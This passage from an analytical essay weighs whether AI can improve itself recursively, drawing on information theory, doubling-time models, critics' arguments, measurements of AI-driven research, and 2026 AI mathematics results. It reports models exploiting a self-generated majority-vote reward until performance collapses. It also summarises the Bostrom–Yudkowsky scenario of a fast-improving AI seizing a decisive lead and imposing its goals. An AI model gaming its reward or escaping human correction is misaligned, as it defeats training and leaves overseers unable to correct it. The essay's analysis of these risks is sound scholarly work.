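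The Zenil revision says that the rules of chess are outside data and that AlphaZero was therefore never in a closed loop. That is a fair use of the words, but it concedes a lot to the transhumanist, because the rules fit on a few pages. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, which came from a short program and a lot of computing.

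The data processing inequality still holds, because the rules of chess already determine the best move in every position. Nobody has enough computing power to work out those moves for chess, but people have done so for checkers. Yampolskiy uses checkers as an example of a limit on self-improvement, since no intelligence can improve on a perfect solution.

### What factoring a number adds

Factoring shows the same thing with less machinery. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 with a pencil and get 8,051. Going back from 8,051 to its factors takes longer, because one may have to try many primes. Yet a number has only one set of prime factors, so the product fixes them completely. In Shannon's terms, the uncertainty that remains about the factors for someone who knows the product is

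*H*(factors | product) = 0

so finding them adds no information.

Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product can be extremely hard. RSA-250, a 250-digit product of two primes, was published as part of a challenge that a security company began in 1991. Nobody announced its factors until 2020, when a team of researchers found them with computing that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. By Shannon's measure the researchers gained no information, because the published number already determined its factors. They still learned, in the ordinary sense, something people had wanted to know for decades, and anyone could check it in a fraction of a second by multiplying.

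Shannon's measure suits an observer who instantly sees every consequence of what she knows. Such an observer would learn nothing from mathematics. Real observers have to work consequences out, which takes time and electricity. The comparison with perpetual motion fails here because the researchers got their knowledge by using computation instead of new data.

Computation can't reveal a fact that doesn't follow from what a system already knows. If someone tosses a coin and hides it under a cup, no amount of thinking will reveal which side is up. Much of medicine and history depends on facts of this kind. A machine might predict a drug's effects from chemistry, much as one can work out a number's factors from the number, but it can't deduce which genes a particular patient has.

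### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues give this difference between ideal and real observers a mathematical form. Take some data *X* and an observer who can afford only *T* steps of computing. Consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to possible data within that time, and choose the one that makes this total smallest:

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the epiplexity of the data. It measures the structure this observer can learn. The other term, which they call the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to the observer.

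A string that alternates 0 and 1 scores low on both entropy and epiplexity. Coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, since the best program for them just assigns every sequence the same probability. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator can stretch a random seed of 256 bits into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole output. But if such generators are as secure as cryptographers believe, an observer with realistic computing power can't distinguish the output from coin tosses, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. In this sense a deterministic program has created information, but the information is useless because its epiplexity is still close to zero.

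Computation can also create structure worth learning. In a cellular automaton, a row of cells changes step by step, and each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbors. There are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the pattern was so regular that the models learned it almost at once. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly with more computing, and the epiplexity was high. The three programs are nearly identical and take equally little computing to run, so an AI that generates its own training data could easily waste a lot of computing on data like rule 30's.

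In another experiment, the researchers changed only the order of the data. They trained some models on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and others on games with the final position first. Both versions contain the same information by Shannon's measure, but working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the models that had to do it acquired more structure. After further training, these models were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at solving chess puzzles.

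The puzzles show that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is useful for a given task. On a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit as a dataset gets longer, but the growth they can guarantee is only logarithmic, much slower than they estimate for some natural data. Still, epiplexity explains how AlphaZero could learn so much from so little without contradicting information theory.

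### Tasks that a system sets itself

Since 2025, researchers have extended self-play from board games to programming. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025), a language model invented small programming problems and then solved them. In some, it was given a program and an input and had to predict the output. In others, it was given a program and an output and had to find an input that would produce it. Factoring is a problem of this kind, with multiplication as the program. In a third kind, it was given inputs and outputs and had to write the program. A computer ran the code to check each answer. The training also rewarded the model for inventing problems that it solved only some of the time, which discouraged trivial or impossible ones.

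According to Zhao and colleagues, the model did better overall on coding and mathematics tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems selected by people. It was already a capable language model that had learned from an enormous amount of human text, but it gained the extra skill from computation and a verifier, without any new human examples.

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, does something similar in mathematics. A language model translated roughly a million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof practises on these and learns from the proofs that a proof checker accepts. Researchers at Meta have trained a model that plants bugs in real software and then repairs them, using the software's own tests to check its work.

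Computation lets these systems work out what their rules and data already imply, and a verifier lets them check which of their guesses are right. To learn facts that don't follow from what they already have, they need data from the world. A cleverer system can learn from fewer observations. In Zenil's experiment, choosing what to observe cut the average time to find the program from about seven rounds to five, but the system still had to make some observations.

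### Where checking is hard

Most problems don't come with a way to score answers. A model can instead answer the same question many times, treat its most common answer as correct, and train on a reward for matching it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which this worked at first, improving both the model's individual answers and the majority answers it trained on. With prolonged training, however, the model learned to exploit the reward, and its performance suddenly collapsed. A model can earn this kind of reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

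Asking a model to criticize its own work has similar limits. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* reports that revising this way usually stops helping after a few rounds, and that models often fail to correct their own mistakes. A different model may be a better judge, but it may not be independent. When Zenil tested 26 language models on predicting digits, their departures from an ideal predictor correlated at 0.47 between models of the same family and 0.29 between models of different families. The test was exploratory and used an artificial task, so it is only weak evidence that AI judges share the blind spots of the systems they judge.

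Even a strict verifier checks only what someone has specified. A proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, and a program can pass every test and still not do what its users need. A clinical trial comes closer to measuring what people care about, but it can take years and may expose patients to harm. A system that learns from such trials therefore gets feedback much more slowly than one that can play millions of games in three days.

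Research on AI includes both kinds of checking. An AI that rewrites a program can measure within minutes whether the new version runs faster. To find out whether a new training method produces a more capable model, the AI may have to train a model on thousands of chips for weeks, then rely on tests that can be as faulty as SWE-bench Verified turned out to be.

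## Whether self-improvement can sustain itself

Even with quick and reliable feedback, a self-improving AI could gradually stop improving if each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Critics who compare self-improvement with perpetual motion for this reason expect it to stall unless people keep supplying more researchers, chips and electricity.

### How long each doubling takes

Suppose that an AI system designs its own successors while the number of people, chips and power stations behind it stays the same. Let its capability be the amount of AI research it can do in a month on those chips. The first doubling of capability takes 12 months, and every later doubling takes *m* times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make the system 1,024 times more capable, but how long they take depends heavily on *m*:

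| *m* | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 2 weeks | just under 39 months | endless doublings within 40 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | about 62 months | about 26 years | growth that keeps slowing but never stops |

When *m* is 0.7, the doublings take 12 months, then 8.4, then 5.9, and so on. Growth is singular in this case because all the doublings, however many there are, fit into 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months. In the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, *m* equals 2^(1 − *r*), so an *m* of 0.7 corresponds to an *r* of about 1.5, and an *m* of 1.2 to an *r* of about 0.74.

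Whatever the value of *m*, every doubling requires continuous work from researchers, human or artificial, and continuous power from the grid to run the chips. The value of *m* describes only how much improvement a month of this work produces.

The 0.7 case cannot continue forever. If the chips draw a steady 100 megawatts, the first doubling uses about 3 × 10^15 joules, and each later one uses 30 per cent less than the one before. After about 230 doublings, the research for the next one would have to use less energy than Landauer's principle requires to erase a single bit, so *m* must rise before then. But the tenth doubling would still use about 35 gigawatt-hours, far above that limit, and would make the system about a thousand times more capable than today's. That would be enough for most of what transhumanists hope for. The dispute is about how large *m* is and how long it stays at that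 value.

A bigger budget doesn't necessarily change *m*. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use. This is the boost that a gain in capability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, which corresponds to an *m* below 1, a small gain leads to bigger gains in later rounds, and if it is below 1, the effect of the gain fades. In Burtsev's simplest model, extra money speeds up every round equally, leaving *m* unchanged. A company might use it to cut the first doubling from 12 months to 6, but if *m* is 1.2, the tenth will still take about five times as long as the first.

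Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that AI has begun to amplify its own improvement, because the progress may come from spending. Slow progress doesn't rule this out either, because the early speedup could be hard to notice. At an *m* of 0.95, the second doubling would take 11.4 months instead of 12.

Burtsev also finds that several companies can cross the threshold together when none of them would cross it alone. For example, if each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's ideas and tools, together they reach 1.1.

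### Harder ideas and more researchers

The main reason to expect an *m* above 1 is that good ideas become harder to find. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer.

His best example is the computer chip. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the end each doubling took about 18 times as much research as at the start. Over some 21 doublings, each took on average about 14 per cent more research than the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, *m* would have been about 1.14.

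The number of researchers would not stay fixed, however, if machines did the research. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described this case in 1985, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* revives his example. If AI programs do the research behind faster chips, each doubling of chip speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. With an *m* of 0.5 and a first doubling that takes two years, growth would become singular within four years. Solomonoff's example leaves out the growing difficulty of the research. If each doubling takes 14 per cent more research than the last and the researchers work twice as fast, *m* rises only to 1.14/2, or 0.57.

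Thorstad replies that the problem is "a feature of problems, not agents", so using AI researchers can't remove it. That is true, but *m* depends on both how hard the problem is and how much research goes into it. Thorstad notes that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research yields, not how much research machines could supply. So the evidence from chips alone can't show whether self-improvement can sustain itself.

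Solomonoff's assumption is also too optimistic, because researchers who think twice as fast don't get twice as much done if they spend most of their time waiting for a new factory. If doubling their speed produced only 10 per cent more research, *m* would be 1.14/1.1, or about 1.04, and growth would gradually slow. Self-improvement can therefore sustain itself only if a doubling of capability adds more to research than to the difficulty of the next doubling.

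The computer scientist Ed Felten thought self-improvement might add very little. In a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he noted that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly over more than 30 years, while computers and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, a system's skill as a designer may grow only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence at time *T* would then be roughly *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth. In the doubling model, *m* would climb towards 2, and at exactly 2 the tenth doubling would take 512 years.

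Some readers objected that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 50 points a year improves its odds against a fixed opponent by a third every year, which is exponential growth. In his reply, CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepts that the two scales make identical predictions, but he considers Elo more natural, partly because the American chess federation had long sorted human players into classes 200 points wide. Ord doubts that either description is clearly right.

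Thorstad uses similar evidence to argue that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He is right that anyone who does say so has to explain what the number means. But whether self-improvement can sustain itself depends on how much faster an improved system makes the next improvement. Neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure that, and the chess programs in Felten's graph didn't design their successors.

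### Whether a good start would last

Even if *m* starts below 1, it may rise later. Chalmers supports his premise that design ability keeps pace with intelligence by pointing out that a modest difference between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for one to design a computer and the other to design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also treats Turing's talent for design as a measure of his general intelligence, though some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer.

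Bostrom's argument has a similar weakness. He models a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If computers double in capability every 18 months under constant effort, he reasons, their resistance must be falling as they improve. In one of his models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. But the effort behind chips wasn't constant, so the historical record doesn't show the falling resistance that the model depends on.

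Thorstad also cites a well-known 1960 model that projected from past growth that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over 8 billion. The population really had been growing that fast, but the conditions behind the growth changed. In Burtsev's model, AI could similarly go through a period of strong self-amplification that ends as researchers exhaust a particular approach. A major new idea could then start another such period.

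Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis extraordinary and asks for correspondingly strong evidence. This seems fair for the claim that growth will continue until machines are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. It is less persuasive against the claim that there will be a few fast doublings, and Thorstad concedes that the growing difficulty of finding ideas may not be a great obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

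### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky replied that December on the website of MIRI, the research institute he had founded.

Chollet mainly argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A clever child who grows up alone in the jungle doesn't become a scientist, because people's abilities come mostly from their language, books and tools. Improving only the brain is like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory, which doesn't raise output if the other machines stay the same.

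Yudkowsky answers that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot of it or having to gather it slowly. People built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days of self-play. He adds that Chollet's argument would also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too.

The comparison with chimpanzees shows that dependence on an environment sets no particular limit. The example of Go is less convincing, because Go's whole environment fits inside a computer. AI research is somewhere in between, since it needs slow training runs as well as quick tests.

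Chollet also argues that it takes a civilization to build an AI, through the work of huge numbers of people, so a single AI could no more build its successor than one person could. Yudkowsky cites a game in which Garry Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. The game shows that adding people can be a very inefficient way to add intelligence. But a thousand researchers can run a thousand different experiments, while the chess players had to settle on one move at a time. Yudkowsky's better point is that the AI wouldn't have to be the single mind Chollet's argument requires, since it makes no practical difference whether the machine is one agent or a hundred working together.

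Chollet's last argument is closest to the perpetual motion comparison. He says that science already improves itself, because each discovery gives scientists better tools, yet its progress is only linear even though the effort behind it keeps growing. Physics, he says, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He thinks bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of communication always cancel the feedback, so real systems don't grow exponentially by improving themselves.

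Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially. That refutes the general claim, but the economy has also had more and more workers, machines and researchers, so it doesn't show that growth can speed up while those inputs stay fixed. He broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science, but blames human bureaucracies and the need for every new scientist to learn the subject from the beginning, whereas an AI could copy what another AI knows. Copying is a real advantage. The claim about bureaucracies may also be true, but he gives no evidence for it in the reply.

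He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had only ordinary computers for their experiments, progress would go perhaps 50 times faster. This implies that each doubling of their speed gets about 48 per cent more research done. If every doubling of capability also needed 14 per cent more research, as it did for chips, *m* would be about 0.77. But if progress went only 5 times faster, each doubling of speed would add about 17 per cent, and *m* would be about 0.97, which is almost no acceleration. Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky had the measurements to choose between these cases.

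### Klainerman's living cell

Klainerman accepts that AI systems can improve parts of the machinery they learn through. AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some that help train its own language model. But he thinks that improving components under human direction is radically different from a process that sustains itself. In October 2026 he compared creating such a process to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals.

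Scientists have tried for about seventy years to make a living system from simple chemicals. They have made many of the components, but nobody has gotten them to sustain one another. Reactions that work separately can fail together. In one lipid-making experiment, for example, adding another compound sharply reduced the yield. John Sutherland, an optimist about this work, wrote in 2017 that the field was "not yet close" to the goal. Klainerman considers self-improving AI even more ambitious, because cells exist, while nobody knows of anything in nature that keeps improving its own ability to improve until it surpasses the human mind.

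Neither a synthetic cell nor Pinker's nuclear vacuum cleaner would break any law of physics. But the comparison illustrates a real difficulty, because a new training method and a faster algorithm may each work well alone but badly together.

Chemists trying to create life start from parts that aren't alive, whereas AI companies already have a working loop of people and machines that produces a better model every few months. They can hand the people's jobs to machines one at a time. A closer comparison is an experiment from 2010, in which a team led by Craig Venter put a genome they had built from synthetic DNA into an existing bacterial cell, and the cell multiplied. AI companies may still need people, just as Venter's team still needed an existing cell.

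Klainerman expects that they will, at least for the foreseeable future, because major improvements in AI require new ideas. Current systems pursue objectives that people give them, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code, and he asks what objective would have led anyone from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. But natural selection never rewarded physics and still produced Einstein, so a process with a narrow objective can produce a mind that goes beyond it. That took billions of years, however, and a self-improving AI would need its new ideas before the old ones ran out.

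### The time one round takes

In the doubling model, capability grows smoothly, but real AI development goes in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, August 2026) shows that these rounds make singular growth much harder to achieve.

Suppose that every round of self-improvement takes six months. The first doubles the system's capability, the next multiplies it by 4, the next by 16, and so on. By the tenth round, capability is doubling about every nine hours on average. Yet after five years there have been only ten rounds, each of which multiplied capability by a finite amount, so capability is enormous but still finite. As long as rounds have a minimum length, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the finite gain from each round.

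Singular growth requires infinitely many rounds before some fixed date, so the time per round has to fall towards zero, and fast enough that the total time is finite. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, so there is no such date. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and even a small, constant gain in each round is enough. Ord proves that singular growth occurs exactly when the times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

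Ever-shorter doubling times don't by themselves mean that a singularity is coming, as the example with six-month rounds shows, though many writers treat them as the sign of one. A minimum round length also changes the forecast for an *m* of 0.7. If each doubling takes one round, that forecast requires the tenth round to take two weeks and the twentieth about ten hours, including all the training and testing. If no round can take less than a month, development reaches that floor after seven doublings and about 37 months. From then on, capability doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth of about 4,000-fold a year.

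Ord thinks a real explosion might follow a similar course. Growth would speed up as machines took over from people, settle at a high but steady rate once rounds of improvement could get no shorter, and level off when the system reached some limit. He considers it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. An AI can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but those changes would probably soon stop helping if the model itself stayed the same. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades.

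Ord doesn't rule out every infinity, because whether something becomes infinite depends on what one measures. If an AI's accuracy on some task rises from 99 to 100 per cent, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite. A graph of that time would show a singularity, even though the AI had only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

### What researchers have measured

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to measure the feedback. They ask whether AI progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed the same. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, which in the doubling model means an *m* below 1.

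In their basic model, a more efficient algorithm affects later research in two ways. It makes the next discovery easier or harder to find, and it makes AI systems more capable, which helps the people or machines doing the research. Suppose that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.5 per cent. It also raises AI capability by 0.5 per cent, and every 1 per cent of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.6 per cent. The effect through capability is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the total is 0.8. Progress accelerates by itself only if the total is above 1. A total of 0.8 corresponds to an *m* of 2^(1 − 0.8), or about 1.15. If AI became twice as useful in research, the total would be 1.1 and *m* about 0.93. (These numbers are only illustrations.)

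Automating all AI research therefore wouldn't be enough to start an explosion, although Good had assumed it would be. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, or if experiments needed more chips than anyone had, the total could stay below 1 even with no people involved.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly 4 times required. They conclude that the feedback isn't strong enough yet but has been getting stronger,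 and they don't rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

The authors acknowledge that this calculation is rough. People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial published in 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19 per cent. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the 9 per cent figure could still be too high, or too low if engineers now underestimate the help they get. The authors would like AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

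In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, so the figure needs an independent check.

The share of the work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's other finding, that there has been no sustained twofold acceleration. But even a twofold acceleration wouldn't prove that the process sustains itself, since a company could double its pace once and then stay at that pace.

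Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might improve quickly at the narrow skills useful for AI research without improving much at other valuable work. Ord points out that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out singular growth, because the feedback may strengthen or weaken later. Still, a measured value above the threshold would be evidence of an acceleration, and the current estimate, which is below it, is evidence against one.

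### What slower growth would mean for arguments about catastrophe

A well-known argument for catastrophic risk from AI depends on an intelligence explosion. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that superintelligence could emerge so quickly that a single project would gain a decisive lead. The AI could then impose its goals on the world, and if those goals conflicted with human survival, people would have no chance to correct the mistake.

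*Against the singularity hypothesis* explains how slower growth would affect this argument. Rival AI systems would have time to compete for power, and people would have time to learn and react. The AI might also lack the overwhelming abilities assumed in the argument. If the danger is far off, safety methods designed for today's systems may not suit the systems that eventually become dangerous.

Some philosophers, such as Joseph Carlsmith, have argued that AI poses a catastrophic risk without assuming an intelligence explosion. Their arguments rely on AI having more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money and influencing people. Thorstad welcomes the change but says they still need a much more detailed account of how such abilities could destroy humanity. He notes that even someone who deliberately used every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of doing so.

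The same doubts count against the hopeful forecasts. Kurzweil expected the singularity to end ageing, hunger and pollution, and the young Yudkowsky wanted to bring it about as fast as possible because he thought it would solve most of the world's problems. If improvement slows after a few doublings, AI may still help with these problems, but there is less reason to expect it to solve them all soon.

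Thorstad's point about time to react is weaker than the rest because it depends on how fast AI improves, not on whether the improvement keeps accelerating. Ord asks what would happen if self-improvement only made progress ten times faster and kept it at that speed. This would be consistent with everything Thorstad says about growth, since there would be no singularity or runaway. But governments would have about five weeks to respond to changes that would otherwise have taken a year.

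## What a more intelligent machine could and could not solve

Problems stay unsolved for different reasons, and extra intelligence would help solve some problems much more than others. Progress in AI could speed up tenfold without medicine or politics speeding up as much. Sorting problems by what blocks them makes it easier to judge claim 4, that superhuman AI will solve problems beyond human reach.

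| Obstacle | Example | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | proving a famous conjecture | find the answer |
| Experiment | learning whether a drug works in people | choose better experiments, and fewer of them |
| Coordination between people | getting rid of measles | make cooperation cheaper or easier |
| Disagreement about values | deciding whether to allow assisted dying | settle the factual part of the dispute |
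| Provable unsolvability | one method for every equation of a certain kind | solve particular cases |

Solving many problems requires overcoming several obstacles. A better malaria vaccine needs a clever design, then trials that run through several malaria seasons, then governments that will pay for it and parents who will accept it. Even if a machine finished the design in an afternoon, most of the work would remain.

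### Mathematics, where search is the obstacle

The best evidence for claim 4 comes from mathematics, where nobody needs a laboratory and a computer can check the answers. The most striking result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes below any given size stays as close as possible to a known estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

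Such a check can still go wrong if the code proves a slightly different statement or the checking program has a bug. The volunteers and researchers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, checked for both problems within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they report that two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the library's statement of the hypothesis and found them identical. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). But the institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, so the listing doesn't indicate doubt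 about the proof.

The situation is less clear-cut for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether the speed of a smooth flow that obeys them can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that one of its internal systems had proved that it can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

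*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times). So the result is probably right, but the 166-page paper may not explain the proof the computer checked.

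OpenAI's proof also lets a specially designed outside force push the fluid, which the official wording of the problem permits. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that a fluid can break down with no outside force at all. Five days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed the result, which depends on a numerical certificate the team had not yet released.

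On 6 October, OpenAI made its largest release, 722 manuscripts claiming solutions to 372 problems or progress on them. It withdrew three within a day because a sign error had undermined one manuscript and two others that depended on it, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but worries about serious errors in the rest, mainly among the proofs that nobody has put into Lean.

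A list of successes is hard to interpret without the failures. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the company claims success or progress on roughly 9 per cent. Sutherland wants it to publish the other problems too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested AI on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the run with a fixed budget, AI solved two of them, or 3 per cent. The sets differ in difficulty and the rates aren't comparable, but AI failed on the great majority of problems in both.

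"Beyond human reach" can also mean different things. In October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists said on 10 November that it was satisfied, although its members don't claim to understand the whole proof. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint, for *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, that the proof builds on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. People could therefore have solved this half of the problem if enough talented ones had worked on it. The other half is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten knows of no comparable earlier work on that, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

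The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence for claim 4, because so many excellent mathematicians had tried it and failed. But even there, a person chose the approach. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and that Claude then overtook him and supplied key steps.

### Proving theorems and inventing concepts

Klainerman thinks results like these do not address the most important part of mathematics. A proof shows that something is true, but mathematicians also want concepts that explain why and lead to new questions. His example is the equation of degree five. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using ordinary arithmetic and roots can solve it. A few years later Évariste Galois used the symmetries of equations' solutions to explain which equations have such formulas. Mathematicians have largely forgotten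 Abel's proof, but Galois's idea transformed algebra and is also used in physics.

By this standard, Klainerman finds the September Navier–Stokes result disappointing. The flows it constructs are extremely complicated and probably unstable, so he thinks we can learn little about real fluids from them. He would learn more from a proof that flows stay smooth except in rare cases, but he considers such a proof far beyond both people and AI at present. He expects machines to take over more of the proving while people choose the questions and invent the concepts.

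Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal (the best-known prize in mathematics) in 2026, predicts the opposite. At the end of his prize lecture in July, he said that within a few years AI would become superhuman at mathematics, including at making new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls this irresponsible, partly because it demoralizes young mathematicians. That is a reason to be careful about announcing such a prediction, but it doesn't affect whether the prediction is true.

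So far, mathematicians' understanding has lagged behind AI's proofs. Another Fields medallist, James Maynard, told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Alpöge admits that he doesn't fully understand the parts of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude worked out, and he expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that "the work on RH can begin" now that a proof exists.

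This supports Klainerman's distinction, but it doesn't show that machines can't invent concepts. Nobody has understood all 17 million lines, so nobody knows whether they contain an idea like Galois's. There are also small signs in Tsimerman's favor. Several mathematicians suspect that the model itself came up with some of the questions that the October manuscripts answer, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI has not said whether it did. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that other researchers have already built on the model's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about points that lie exactly one unit apart. A clearer test would be whether mathematicians adopt a definition that a machine introduced and use it to prove new theorems.

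Outside mathematics, people can often use an answer they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. They could do so because they saw patients get better, which no computer could have checked for them.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He thinks people who expect superhuman AI to cure cancer quickly are making this mistake. Nobody can find out how a cell ages just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Cells also grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take days, months or years. Kelly says that even physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles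 without a particle collider.

A defender of claim 4 might reply that the machine could run its experiments in simulation. Kelly answers that a simulation is faster than reality only because it leaves something out, and that researchers must test it against reality to learn whether the omission matters. A simulation of every molecule in a body would run more slowly than the body. Kelly is right about complete simulations, but scientists rarely need one. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring nearly everything about the moon except its motion. They can trust this simplification because they have centuries of observations to test it against, and nobody has anything as reliable for ageing.

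Kelly goes too far when he implies that reading teaches us little about the body. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers described how fish oil changes the blood, and others described related blood problems in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes fingers go cold and numb. Almost nobody had connected the two. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial published three years later found that it helped some patients. A machine that had read every medical paper might find thousands of such connections, but people would still have to test them in trials.

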